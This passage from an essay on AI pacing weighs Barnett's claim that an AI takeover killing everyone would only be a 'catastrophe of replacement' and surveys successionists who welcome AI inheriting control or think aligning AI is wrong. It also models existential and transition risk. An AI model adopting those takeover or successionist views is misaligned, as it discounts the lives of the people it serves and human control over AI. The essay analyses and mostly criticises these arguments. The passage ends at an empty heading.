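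Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), an article in a technology magazine, does much better. It explains that the paper covers only people alive today and, in a section on limitations, that the analysis doesn't translate directly into policy. It also calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking". The emphasis has certainly changed, but the central argument was already in the 2003 paper and the 2014 book.

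Mindplex reports that Beff Jezos, Verdon's online persona, congratulated Bostrom on endorsing AI accelerationism and said that the greatest existential risk is deceleration. Bostrom's paper doesn't support that statement. It recommends a pause before deployment in many cases, and it sets aside the impersonal perspective, from which Bostrom says existential risk becomes the central concern. Its calculation is about the lifespans of people now alive, so it can't show which danger is greatest for humanity's whole future.

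People also make the argument without the models. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post from late November 2026, argues against a pause on the ground that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". It compares a moderate existential risk with never developing superintelligence. Its reason for treating a pause as close to never is that investors would lose confidence and progress would be hard to restart. If that is right, a pause could delay superintelligence for far longer than intended. But the slogan is true only if superintelligence is never built. In Bostrom's basic model, about 22% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait. At the present death rate, the figure would be closer to 8%.

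## Is the future lost if AI systems replace humanity?

If AI systems killed everyone, they might build a civilisation and settle the galaxy. Whether the long-term future would be lost depends on how good that civilisation would be. Barnett thinks this possibility defeats the usual case for putting safety ahead of speed, because a takeover could kill everyone now alive and still leave the next billion years full of intelligent life.

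### An asteroid leaves no successors

Barnett made the argument in January 2026. It has roughly six steps:

1. Bostrom ranked safety above speed because an existential catastrophe would destroy the whole future, which could hold far more than 10²³ lives.
2. A large enough asteroid would do that. It would kill everyone and leave nobody to settle other planets.
3. AI systems that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. They would probably build a civilisation, which could spread to the stars.
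4. An AI takeover is therefore a "catastrophe of replacement". Eight billion people would die, but intelligent life from Earth would keep its future.
5. The lives AI might take then belong on the same scale as the lives it might save through faster medical progress and greater wealth. Any AI able to kill everyone would also be able to do enormous good.
6. So the case for a delay depends on how much risk it removes and how many people die while they wait. Astronomical numbers can't settle the matter.

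Barnett thinks a one-year delay in AI development would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. But he thinks a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point would not be, because nearly a billion people would die whom AI-enabled medicine might have saved.

Simply counting lives leads to the same conclusions about both delays. One percentage point of risk to eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and about 62 million people die each year. The first delay saves 800 million lives in expectation and loses at most 62 million. The second saves 80 million and loses 620 million or more. Reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 15 months, compared with 10 million years on Bostrom's premises. Step 4 accounts for nearly all of the difference.

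Step 3 doesn't hold for every way that AI could cause extinction. Toby Tremlett, replying to Barnett, pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could keep themselves running. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. Barnett's argument is not a reason to discount that kind of risk.

Step 2 is also less secure than it looks. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region of space at around 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies this part of the cosmos. If those who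 replaced us would be as good as we are, he estimates that preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than people assume. The remaining loss would still be astronomical, so the asteroid remains a far greater disaster than a takeover by equally good AI.

### Barnett's account of the 2003 paper

Bostrom measured delay and extinction in the same unit, potential future lives. Barnett is therefore wrong to say that Bostrom compared 10²³ future lives with the few billion that faster technology might save. On Bostrom's lower estimate, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time, so each century of delay loses about 10²³ lives. Each year loses about 10²¹, more than a hundred billion times the present population. Delay still matters less than extinction, but only because the future is so long. A billion years contains ten million centuries, which makes 10³⁰ lives in all, so a 1%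 chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10²⁸ lives.

The figure of 10²³ is the population of a single century. If it were the total for all time, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 10²¹ lives, as many as a one-year delay would lose, and Bostrom's ranking of risk reduction above speed would no longer hold. He considers the lives of existing people only in the last section of his paper.

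This correction doesn't affect Barnett's main objection, that an AI takeover would leave the future intact, but it does expose a problem with step 5. If an AI civilisation would be exactly as good as a human one, building AI sooner would also start the settlement of space sooner, and on the total view each second gained would be worth more than ten trillion lives. A strict total utilitarian would then have little interest in weighing eight billion deaths against new medicines, because she would accept certain human extinction if it brought settlement forward by one second.

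Barnett does not believe this, since he would wait a year to remove ten percentage points of risk. He concentrates on people alive today because he thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. He notes that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and that almost nobody would support a ruinous war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. His conclusion depends on this scepticism about forecasting as well as on the claim about replacement.

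### Does replacement count as an existential catastrophe?

Barnett writes that Bostrom's argument was specifically about risks that would eliminate all intelligent life on Earth. But the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers risks that would drastically curtail that life's potential. Bostrom took the definition from his paper of the year before, in which AI takeover appears twice.

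Bostrom describes two ways a superintelligence could cause disaster. In the first, someone tells it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He lists this among "bangs", his name for sudden extinctions. In the second, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it. He lists this among "shrieks", futures that achieve only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He tried to rank the bangs roughly by probability, and put superintelligence fourth and asteroids and comets tenth.

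Barnett's reading has some support in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Its abstract equates safety with "the probability that colonization will eventually occur", and the calculating machine might well colonise other stars to get more material. But Bostrom valued colonisation for the worthwhile lives it would make possible, so the stars' energy would still be wasted if nobody in the colonies had such a life.

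Calling an outcome existential doesn't establish how much would be lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, counts human extinction as existential only on the assumption that extinction would end humanity's prospects. It adds that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects has to define what makes the successors a continuation of humanity. MacAskill's essay for Forethought similarly argues that to think an AI takeover is bad in the long term, someone has to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none.

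We can work out how close the two would have to be for Barnett's argument to succeed on the total view. Let *q* be the value of an AI-run future as a share of a human-run one, *f* the reduction in the chance of a takeover, *d* the delay in years and ℓ the share of the future's value that each year of delay loses. A delay is worthwhile, roughly, if

*f*(1 − *q*) > ℓ*d*.

Barnett rejects a ten-year delay that would reduce the risk by one percentage point. If the future lasts a billion years, a total utilitarian should accept that delay when 1 − *q* is greater than one in a million, meaning that an AI-run future would be more than 0.0001% worse than a human-run one. Rejecting the delay on total utilitarian grounds therefore requires "about as valuable" to mean almost exactly as valuable, or better.

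### How good would an AI civilisation be?

The best-known doubt is that AI systems might not be conscious. Bostrom calls a rich civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry comes from a deep confusion, because it assumes without justification that biological matter has some special quality that computers can't reproduce.

Bostrom's higher estimate of the lives at stake includes minds that run on computers, so he doesn't assume that the future is lost if AI systems replace humanity. However, he was counting simulated people with experiences indistinguishable from ours, and AI systems built for other purposes might have very different minds. Dylan Richardson, who also replied to Barnett, considers AI consciousness quite plausible but doubts that it would resemble ours. An AI might have only brief mental episodes that begin and end with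 each task. It might feel bursts of agony that stop only when a human approves of its work. Or there might be one enormous mind where we expect a population. Richardson doubts that such minds would settle the cosmos. Someone can take all these possibilities seriously and still think that a computer could host a happy person.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. He would see some good in an AI getting what it wanted, even if he strongly disagreed with its values. He also doubts that humans are naturally kinder than an AI whose makers had failed to align it.

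This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks our species matters more simply because it is ours, but an impartial observer can still judge one civilisation to be much better than another. Bostrom's calculating machine might be conscious and satisfied with its calculations. By his estimates, the energy of a single star could instead run 10²⁵ human-like minds, each with friendships and plans. Someone who counts satisfied preferences has to decide how much that one machine adds to the total, which could easily be a tiny fraction of what those minds would add.

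An AI civilisation could also contain more suffering than happiness. Replacement would then be worse than the asteroid, since nobody suffers in an empty galaxy. The same could be true of a human civilisation. In a reply to Barnett, Charlie Guthmann observed that nobody knows whether a humanity that spread through space would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, the argument for hurrying fails too, because delaying a bad future is no loss.

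The AI civilisation might also turn out better than ours. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, asked whether dinosaurs would have argued against their own extinction, although it may have helped mammals and eventually humans to emerge. The example shows that successors can be an improvement, but not that they usually are. Also, nobody could choose what came after the dinosaurs.

If we had no idea which civilisation would be better, the expected difference might be zero, but we have some evidence. An AI civilisation that began by killing eight billion people would already have shown how it treats conscious beings who are in its way. People have also driven many species to extinction, but a human-run future doesn't have to begin with a massacre. Barnett points out that current AI models seem ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations. That is evidence that a violent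 takeover is unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the character of an AI that had carried one out.

Complete ignorance about the value of an AI civilisation would still be a reason to wait. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth half as much as a human one or one and a half times as much. If a human-run future is worth 100, replacement now also has an expected value of 100. But if people could first find out which kind of AI they had, and hand over only to the better kind, the expected value would be 125. If each year of waiting lost a billionth of the future's value, the chance to find out would justify a very long delay. This calculation optimistically assumes that people would learn the answer and act on it. Even so, waiting keeps the choice open, because humans who stay in control can create AI successors later, whereas replacement by AI systems that kill everyone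 is probably irreversible.

### Would preventing a takeover only postpone it?

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, replied to Barnett the day after the essay appeared. He argued that the harm from an AI takeover would be mainly short-term only if the AI-run and human-run futures differed in value by less than one part in a billion, and probably by far less. If the future holds 10³⁰ lives, a difference of one part in 10²⁰ is equivalent to ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. He thought it extremely unlikely that the two futures would be so close in value.

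Denkenberger is right about the size of the stakes, but a difference in value could favor either future, so the reasons for expecting an AI-run future to be worse still matter. He noted that the vast majority of people expect it to be worse.

Barnett answered in February that Denkenberger had assumed too much, because preventing a takeover now would probably only postpone the loss of human control, rather than keep humans in control for billions of years. If AI took over in 2500 instead of 2050, and the same civilisation followed, the only difference would be 450 years of human control, which is almost nothing in a billion years. This is the "washing out" objection, that the effects of what we do now fade until they make no difference to the distant future. Barnett thinks anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of that future has to show that the delay would have a permanent and predictable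 effect.

Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but he said that Barnett's reply treats this loss as 100% certain. He argued that the stakes would still be astronomical if the probability were 99%, or even 99.9999999%.

The second of those figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an AI-run future is worth half as much as a human-run one, and a ten-year delay cuts the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. By the formula above, with a billion-year future and a 1% chance that human control would last, the delay gains about 5,000 times as much as it loses. If the chance of lasting were two in a million, the gain would equal the loss. At one in a billion, Denkenberger's extreme case, the delay would lose about 2,000 times as much as it gained. The gain would still be worth far more than eight billion lives, but the ten years of lost settlement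 would be worth even more. So even a small chance that human control lasts restores Bostrom's ranking, as long as it is well above two in a million.

The objection also assumes that losing control early would have the same outcome as losing it late. A transfer of power that people had spent centuries preparing for might produce quite different successors from a violent takeover in 2050. Denkenberger counted a future as human-controlled even if the humans in charge were no longer biological.

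Barnett himself expects AI control of the world to last. He describes the transition to it as inevitable and doesn't suggest that it would later reverse. If AI systems will run the world for billions of years, it could matter permanently which ones take over. The effect would fade only if all of them ended up building much the same civilisation.

### What evidence would settle it?

People can sometimes influence the distant future without forecasting it in detail. The post *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* explains that some conditions last for a very long time once the world enters them, and that the world could enter some of them soon. Extinction is the obvious example. Most of the projects that Greaves and MacAskill recommend in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) are attempts to steer the world towards or away from such conditions. It would therefore help to know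 whether human control could be one of them.

No regime or set of values has stayed fixed for long, which suggests that the future would not be lost. MacAskill replies in his Forethought essay that past instability doesn't rule out a permanent outcome, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, they can't choose the next generation's values and their institutions change over time. Advanced AI might remove these limits. People could train an AI to enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still followed the constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's systems.

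Much of this depends on questions that researchers can study now, such as whether a model's values survive further training and whether anyone can read those values reliably from the model's internal workings. If the answer to both is yes, people might be able to make a human-run future last, but if both answers are no, Barnett's expectation that people will lose control becomes more plausible.

In the LessWrong discussion *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, one reader raised another difficulty, objecting to MacAskill that settlements around different stars couldn't communicate well enough to stay alike, because no message travels faster than light. That seems right, but settlements can drift apart without losing every trace of their origin. French and Romanian have been changing separately for well over a thousand years, and they are still far more like each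 other than like Chinese. A takeover would make no lasting difference only if settlements founded by humans and settlements founded by AI drifted towards the same mixture of good and bad.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a more radical version of the objection in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. If the universe goes on forever, good and bad effects might follow any action at random without end. The ratio of good to bad would then approach equality whatever we did, and any difference our choice made at the start would vanish from the ratio. He adds that even someone who is 99.9% sure the universe isn't like this can't ignore the remaining 0.1%, because infinite quantities make the calculation unworkable. But the lives that earlier AI might save would vanish from the ratio too, so an advocate of speed who uses this argument needs some reason to stop counting after a certain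 date.

Grilo offered a more practical version, suggesting that how far ahead we can predict depends on how much the world changes in the meantime. If AI made the economy grow ten times faster, we might be able to see only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. He meant this to support Barnett, but it also weakens Barnett's argument, because the cures and wealth Barnett expects would arrive during that upheaval. Guthmann made the same objection more bluntly, writing that an advocate of speed can't plead ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed.

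### People who welcome AI successors

The idea that machines might rightly inherit the future is older than the dispute about pausing AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book, and Bostrom cited his later work in the 2003 paper. More recently, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), has argued that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it calmly. These views are reasons to fear replacement less, but not to bring it about sooner, because even an inevitable event could happen in 2040 or 2140.

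In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) describes Dan Faggella as believing that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) classes Faggella among the more nuanced successionists because he explicitly opposes tormenting or destroying people. Such a duty would give us a reason to build AI, but also to make sure that what we build really is superior.

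Shapiro once held the same view and now rejects it, though he still finds the arguments for it compelling. One is that no law of nature requires humans to always be more capable than machines. That is surely true, but a more capable civilisation could still be a worse one, as the example of the calculating machine shows.

Some successionists have a direct reason to want faster AI development. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition by the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, under which successionists think it is wrong even to align AI systems with human values. Supporters of a pause mainly want time to align AI, so someone who thinks alignment is wrong has no use for that time. The founders of e/acc also have a reason to hurry, because they welcome non-biological minds and want civilisation to capture more energy. Barnett belongs to neither group. He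 thinks replacement would be a disaster for the people it killed, and he uses the idea of succession only to remove an objection to speed. His argument for speed is that it would benefit people alive today.

Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres, who reproduces the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), reports that many readers took it as support for replacing humanity, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. But Musk had backed Amodei's call to slow down just weeks earlier, so whatever he meant by the post, he evidently didn't think it required the fastest possible progress.

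Others value AI as a backup for civilisation. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposing views of AI risk, reports a suggestion that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. Such a backup would be valuable if humanity died out from some other cause, but it would be a poor reason to accept a greater risk of extinction.

Torres objects that the word "successionism" obscures how many people in the technology industry want something similar. In Torres's account, most of them reject replacement by separate AI systems but hope that transformed humans, perhaps merged with machines or uploaded to computers, will replace our biological species. Under Bostrom's definition, that outcome need not be an existential catastrophe. Whether the change would be good depends partly on whether the people affected chose it.

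Handing over control is a different case because people survive. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls an AI developer at a major laboratory who could see no outcome other than permanent rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this future, but he feared extinction more. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports one, but Williams doesn't believe him. If the estimate is roughly right, Barnett has good grounds to expect that human control will be temporary. But people who plan a permanent handover have strong reason to be careful about which AI receives control.

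For someone who is certain that machines should inherit the galaxy, starting a decade late would also lose only about a hundred-millionth of the future. If ten years of further research made it even one percentage point more likely that the successors would be conscious and happy, the expected gain would be about a million times the loss.

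## Can faster development lower existential risk?

Some advocates of faster AI agree that preventing an existential catastrophe should come first, but think faster development is the way to do it. The world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can engineer viruses. If these could end civilisation in any given year, and better technology would protect us, delaying that technology also adds risk. Someone who argues this way can share all the values Bostrom expressed in 2003 and disagree with him only about the facts.

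### State risk and transition risk

State risk is a danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having nuclear arsenals. If the chance of a civilisation-ending war is 0.1% a year, the risk is about 1% over ten years and nearly 10% over a century. It stops accumulating only when the condition ends, perhaps because countries disarm or someone invents a reliable defence.

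Transition risk is the one-time danger of going through a change, such as the first launch of a superintelligence. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, delaying it by a year can change that risk only through what people learn or prepare during the year.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, from the risk of a transition. Faster development reduces state risk because humanity leaves the dangerous condition sooner. It doesn't reduce the risk of a transition that would be equally dangerous at any date, and it increases transition risk if people would have used the extra time to prepare.

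### Less time at each level of danger

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, make the most developed case for speed as a safety measure. Their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), began as a draft Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019. They object that earlier economic studies assumed stagnation was perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

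They worked through the reasoning in a version from a year earlier, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024). Suppose that the danger per year depends only on how advanced technology is. The total danger from each level of technology is then the yearly danger at that level multiplied by the number of years the world spends there. If δ(*A*) is the yearly danger at level *A*, and *s*(*A*) is the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level, the total is

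*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *s*(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−*X*). A stage with a danger of 0.1% a year contributes about 5% if it lasts 50 years. If technology moves twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and contributes about 2.5%.

This holds even when the next stage is more dangerous than the present one, because humanity was going to pass through that stage anyway and would now spend less time getting there. People living through the acceleration might still think it reckless, since they would see the yearly danger rise sooner.

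The argument works only if the danger eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. If it does, reaching safety faster raises the chance of getting there. Stopping forever is the worst choice in either case, because even a small constant danger eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that going back wouldn't help. The world of 1924 may have been much safer than today's, but returning to it would mean living through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

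### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Nothing so far shows that later technology will be safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that without a reason to expect this, speeding up would be "blind hope". They find a reason in the economics of pollution. As a poor country industrialises, its air gets dirtier, but once its people are rich enough, they start paying to clean it up. Pollution plotted against income therefore forms an upside-down U, which economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think existential risk could follow the same curve.

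In their model, a society decides how much of what it could consume to give up for safety, whether by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. If *x* is the share it keeps for consumption, the yearly danger is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β.

In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the danger, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. At first people are poor and extra consumption matters a lot to them, so they give up none of it for safety. As they get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives while the lives themselves become more valuable to protect, so they give up more and more. The danger rises, peaks and then falls. The example assumes that the society discounts future well-being by 2% a year, so this result doesn't depend on concern for the distant future.

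An expected boom also helps before it arrives, because people who look forward to a better future have more reason to protect it today.

If the example starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, the danger is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

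That gain is real but small compared with common estimates of the danger from AI. If faster development made an AI catastrophe two percentage points more likely, the added risk would outweigh the gain from the ten-year jump.

The curve also depends on doubling someone's income more than halving what an extra dollar is worth to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it does. If it didn't, safety spending would never grow fast enough, a catastrophe would be certain in the long run, and faster growth could make it happen sooner.

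### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

Like Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed, this argument depends on the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad complains that people mostly assert the hypothesis without defending it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree and offer their model as the missing defence.

According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis but still rejects it. The 2019 draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Even a society that chose to consume less couldn't easily forget how to make a pathogen.

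Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which danger rises with technology, survives this criticism. It answers the objection as stated, but only by assuming that β is larger than α. This means that a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all its new wealth on safety could always make itself safer. That is plausible for pandemics, where money buys vaccines and better ventilation, but less obvious for a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, because what's missing may be ideas rather than money.

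In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter objected that governments pay for dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and would still fear it however rich they became. Aschenbrenner also conceded in the draft that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research ran into diminishing returns.

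If Thorstad is right that no safe period is coming, Bostrom's ranking would be much weaker. But the argument that faster development leads to safety would fail completely, because it would lead only to more danger.

### What the paper assumes about policy and about AI

The Kuznets curve describes what a society does if it responds sensibly to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results on policy assume the best possible policy, as judged by an ordinary, fairly impatient planner. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk falls far short of this standard.

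They give an example in which faster development makes extinction certain. In it, laws and safeguards improve at the same rate however fast technology moves, making the danger from any given technology inversely proportional to the square of time. If technology grows slightly slower than in proportion to time, the total danger over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows slightly faster, the total is infinite and humanity certainly won't survive.

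Trammell and Aschenbrenner think only a severe and lasting policy failure would make slower progress the safer course. Competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, could plausibly cause such a failure.

Their main result also applies only to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the danger speeds up together. They say it has no implications for speeding up some technologies and not others. To reduce the risk of pandemics, for example, it may be better to speed up vaccines and hold back the tools for engineering pathogens than to speed up or slow down everything. A policy of building AI faster speeds up one technology. Its supporters can reply that AI will speed up research in every other field, but it may not help defenders as much as attackers, and parliaments will still take months to pass a law.

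The results change again for transition risk. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two examples: work at a frontier virology laboratory and "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact". If each discovery carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, making the discoveries sooner brings the danger forward without changing the total risk.

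More generally, they let the yearly danger depend on the speed of progress raised to some power, ζ (zeta). Suppose that progress doubles in speed, so that a series of discoveries takes half as long:

- If ζ is 0.5, the yearly danger rises by about 40% and the total falls by about 30%.
- If ζ is 1, the yearly danger doubles and the total stays the same.
- If ζ is 2, the yearly danger quadruples and the total doubles.

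A good policy response could make faster development safer than these figures indicate, because people facing several dangers at once have more reason to pay for protection. One safeguard may also cover all the dangers. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses works as well for ten risky experiments as for one. But every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't claim that this holds in general.

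By December 2025 they had made the conclusion more precise. If danger rises more than proportionally with speed, there is a rate of progress that minimizes total risk, and going faster than that increases it. That rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk. This is a good argument against stopping forever, but it doesn't show whether AI in 2026 is moving too slowly or too fast.

### Pethokoukis's version

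James Pethokoukis brought the argument to a wider audience in January 2025 with *AI acceleration*, an article in his newsletter *Faster, Please!* The article's full title describes acceleration as "the solution to AI risk". He was writing about the version of the paper published in December 2024.

He explains both of its main ideas accurately. He compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a slow climber spends longer on each one, and he describes how rich societies come to pay for safety. He also mentions Jones's more cautious work on AI and growth. He does not oppose all regulation. He contrasts slowing all technology with targeted rules, and he lists Aschenbrenner's proposals, which include tighter security at AI laboratories and government oversight of the most advanced projects.

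However, he leaves out transition risk, which has its own section in the paper and is one of the three caveats in its conclusion. The omission affects his main example. He writes that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the danger. If the danger is 1% per year, the total risk is 4.9% over five years and 18.2% over 20, so he is right. But if the danger is 1% per step, the total is 9.6% at either speed. The example also assumes that people take the same ten safe steps however much they hurry.

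Pethokoukis also drops the condition that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote about technology in general, whereas he ends by warning that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". He never mentions that the more optimistic results assume the best possible policy. He remarks that rich countries sometimes regulate too much, but in the paper heavy regulation is a large part of what eventually makes the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner single out Andreessen's manifesto and say their work doesn't support the view that society should never give up much for safety.

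Earlier in the same article, Pethokoukis reports Aschenbrenner's warning that an international race through rapid AI progress would create extreme risks, but he doesn't try to reconcile this warning with his own conclusion.

In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner promoted the early draft with the line "it is growth that leads to safety".

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's response to the December 2025 version, goes further than Pethokoukis. It quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation that faster growth can increase transition risk, but dismisses this exception as extremely narrow and concludes, "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Like Verdon, it treats a pause as permanent, although ten more years at a danger of 0.1% a year would add only about one percentage point to the total risk.

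### How long should we wait if only survival counts?

A simple model shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let *p*₀ be the chance that launching superintelligence today would cause an existential catastrophe, and let safety work reduce that chance at a rate *r*. Let *h* be the existential risk per year from everything else, and suppose that a successful launch would end it. If the launch comes after *t* years, humanity's chance of survival is

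e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

The first part is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. The product is largest when

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*) / *h*].

If this is negative, it is best not to wait. The table shows the best wait when safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year (*r* ≈ 0.105). In the last column, the only loss from waiting is a billionth of humanity's future each year.

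| AI risk if launched today | Other risk is 1% a year | Other risk is 0.1% a year | Only a billionth a year is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | 16 years | 147 years |
| 20% | 8 years | 29 years | 160 years |
| 50% | 17 years | 38 years | 169 years |

Suppose the existential risk from AI is 20% and the risk from other causes is 1% a year. The first year of waiting reduces the AI risk by about two percentage points, while the other risks reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 0.8 points (1% of 80%). Waiting is therefore worthwhile at first. The gain shrinks as the AI risk falls, and after eight years, with the AI risk down to 8.7%, it no longer exceeds the loss from other risks. Launching at that point gives humanity about an 84% chance of survival, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. If the other risks total only 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile for 29 years and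 raises the chance of survival to about 96%.

With the same AI risk and rate of safety work, Bostrom's basic model gave a wait of only eight months for people now alive, because it is based on each person's chance of dying rather than the chance that humanity ends.

Launching immediately at a 20% risk would be best only if the risk from other sources were above 2.6% a year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 93% chance of destroying itself within a century even without superintelligence. Few people who want faster AI seem to believe the risk is that high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk at 0.1% a year in their example, and they cite an estimate that natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes total less than one in 870,000 a year. If those natural risks were the only other ones, it would be best to wait more than 90 years.

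The model also assumes that superintelligence would end every other existential risk, which favors faster development. If it ended only half of a 0.1% yearly risk, the optimal delay would increase from 29 years to 36.

A supporter of speed can more reasonably question the rate of safety progress, *r*. If we learn nothing by waiting, *r* is zero and there is no reason to wait. If the AI risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by only 1% a year, launching at once is best when the other risk is 1% a year, but waiting 79 years is best when the other risk is 0.1% a year.

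Damon Binder had built a similar model in a 2021 forum post, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background risk. The formula above gives the same rule if safety means the chance that a launch succeeds. If the background risk is 1% a year, people should wait as long as each year raises the chance of success by more than 1% of its current value.

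### Progress that brings the end forward

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether humanity will ever suffer a catastrophe. In the Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that the date of a catastrophe matters too. He considers a burst of progress that moves everything forward together, including science, the economy and moral ideas.

Suppose that life gets steadily better for ten decades, so that the first is worth 1, the second 2 and the tenth 10, and then civilisation ends. The total is 55. Now suppose that a burst of progress lets people start at 2 instead of 1. If an outside event such as an asteroid fixes the end date, they still get ten decades, worth 2 up to 11, and the total rises to 65. But if the end comes from something people invent after the decade worth 10, they get only nine decades, worth 2 up to 10, and the total falls to 54.

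If the end comes from an invention in this way, faster progress is harmful however quickly life improves. Although Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speed can't make an inevitable catastrophe more likely, it can still make one happen sooner.

Besides asteroids, Ord lists the death of the Sun and supervolcanoes as endings that faster progress wouldn't bring forward. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence might all come earlier if progress sped up. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he isn't arguing against progress. He complains that people who celebrate its benefits rarely ask whether it would also bring the end forward. He thinks economists have missed this question because their models usually let progress continue for ever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi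 scheme in which the debt never comes due.

One could reply that progress makes the future longer by protecting us from natural disasters. Ord would be delighted if someone could show this, but he doubts it, because natural dangers are small and progress seems to have created larger ones.

Another reply is to speed up only the helpful kinds of progress, such as better vaccines and safety research. Ord calls this differential progress, which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. But he points out that if advancing all progress together would be bad, and advancing some of it would be good, then advancing the rest must be worse than advancing everything. That could be a reason to support moral and institutional progress while delaying some science and technology.

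A supporter of differential progress can accept most of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument and still want AI to slow down. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post that criticises the assumption that halting technology would keep the world as it is, also agrees that standing still is dangerous. But it describes a trade-off between two sets of risks, and says people can reasonably disagree about whether to accelerate, favour certain technologies or stop.

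### Do pauses backfire?

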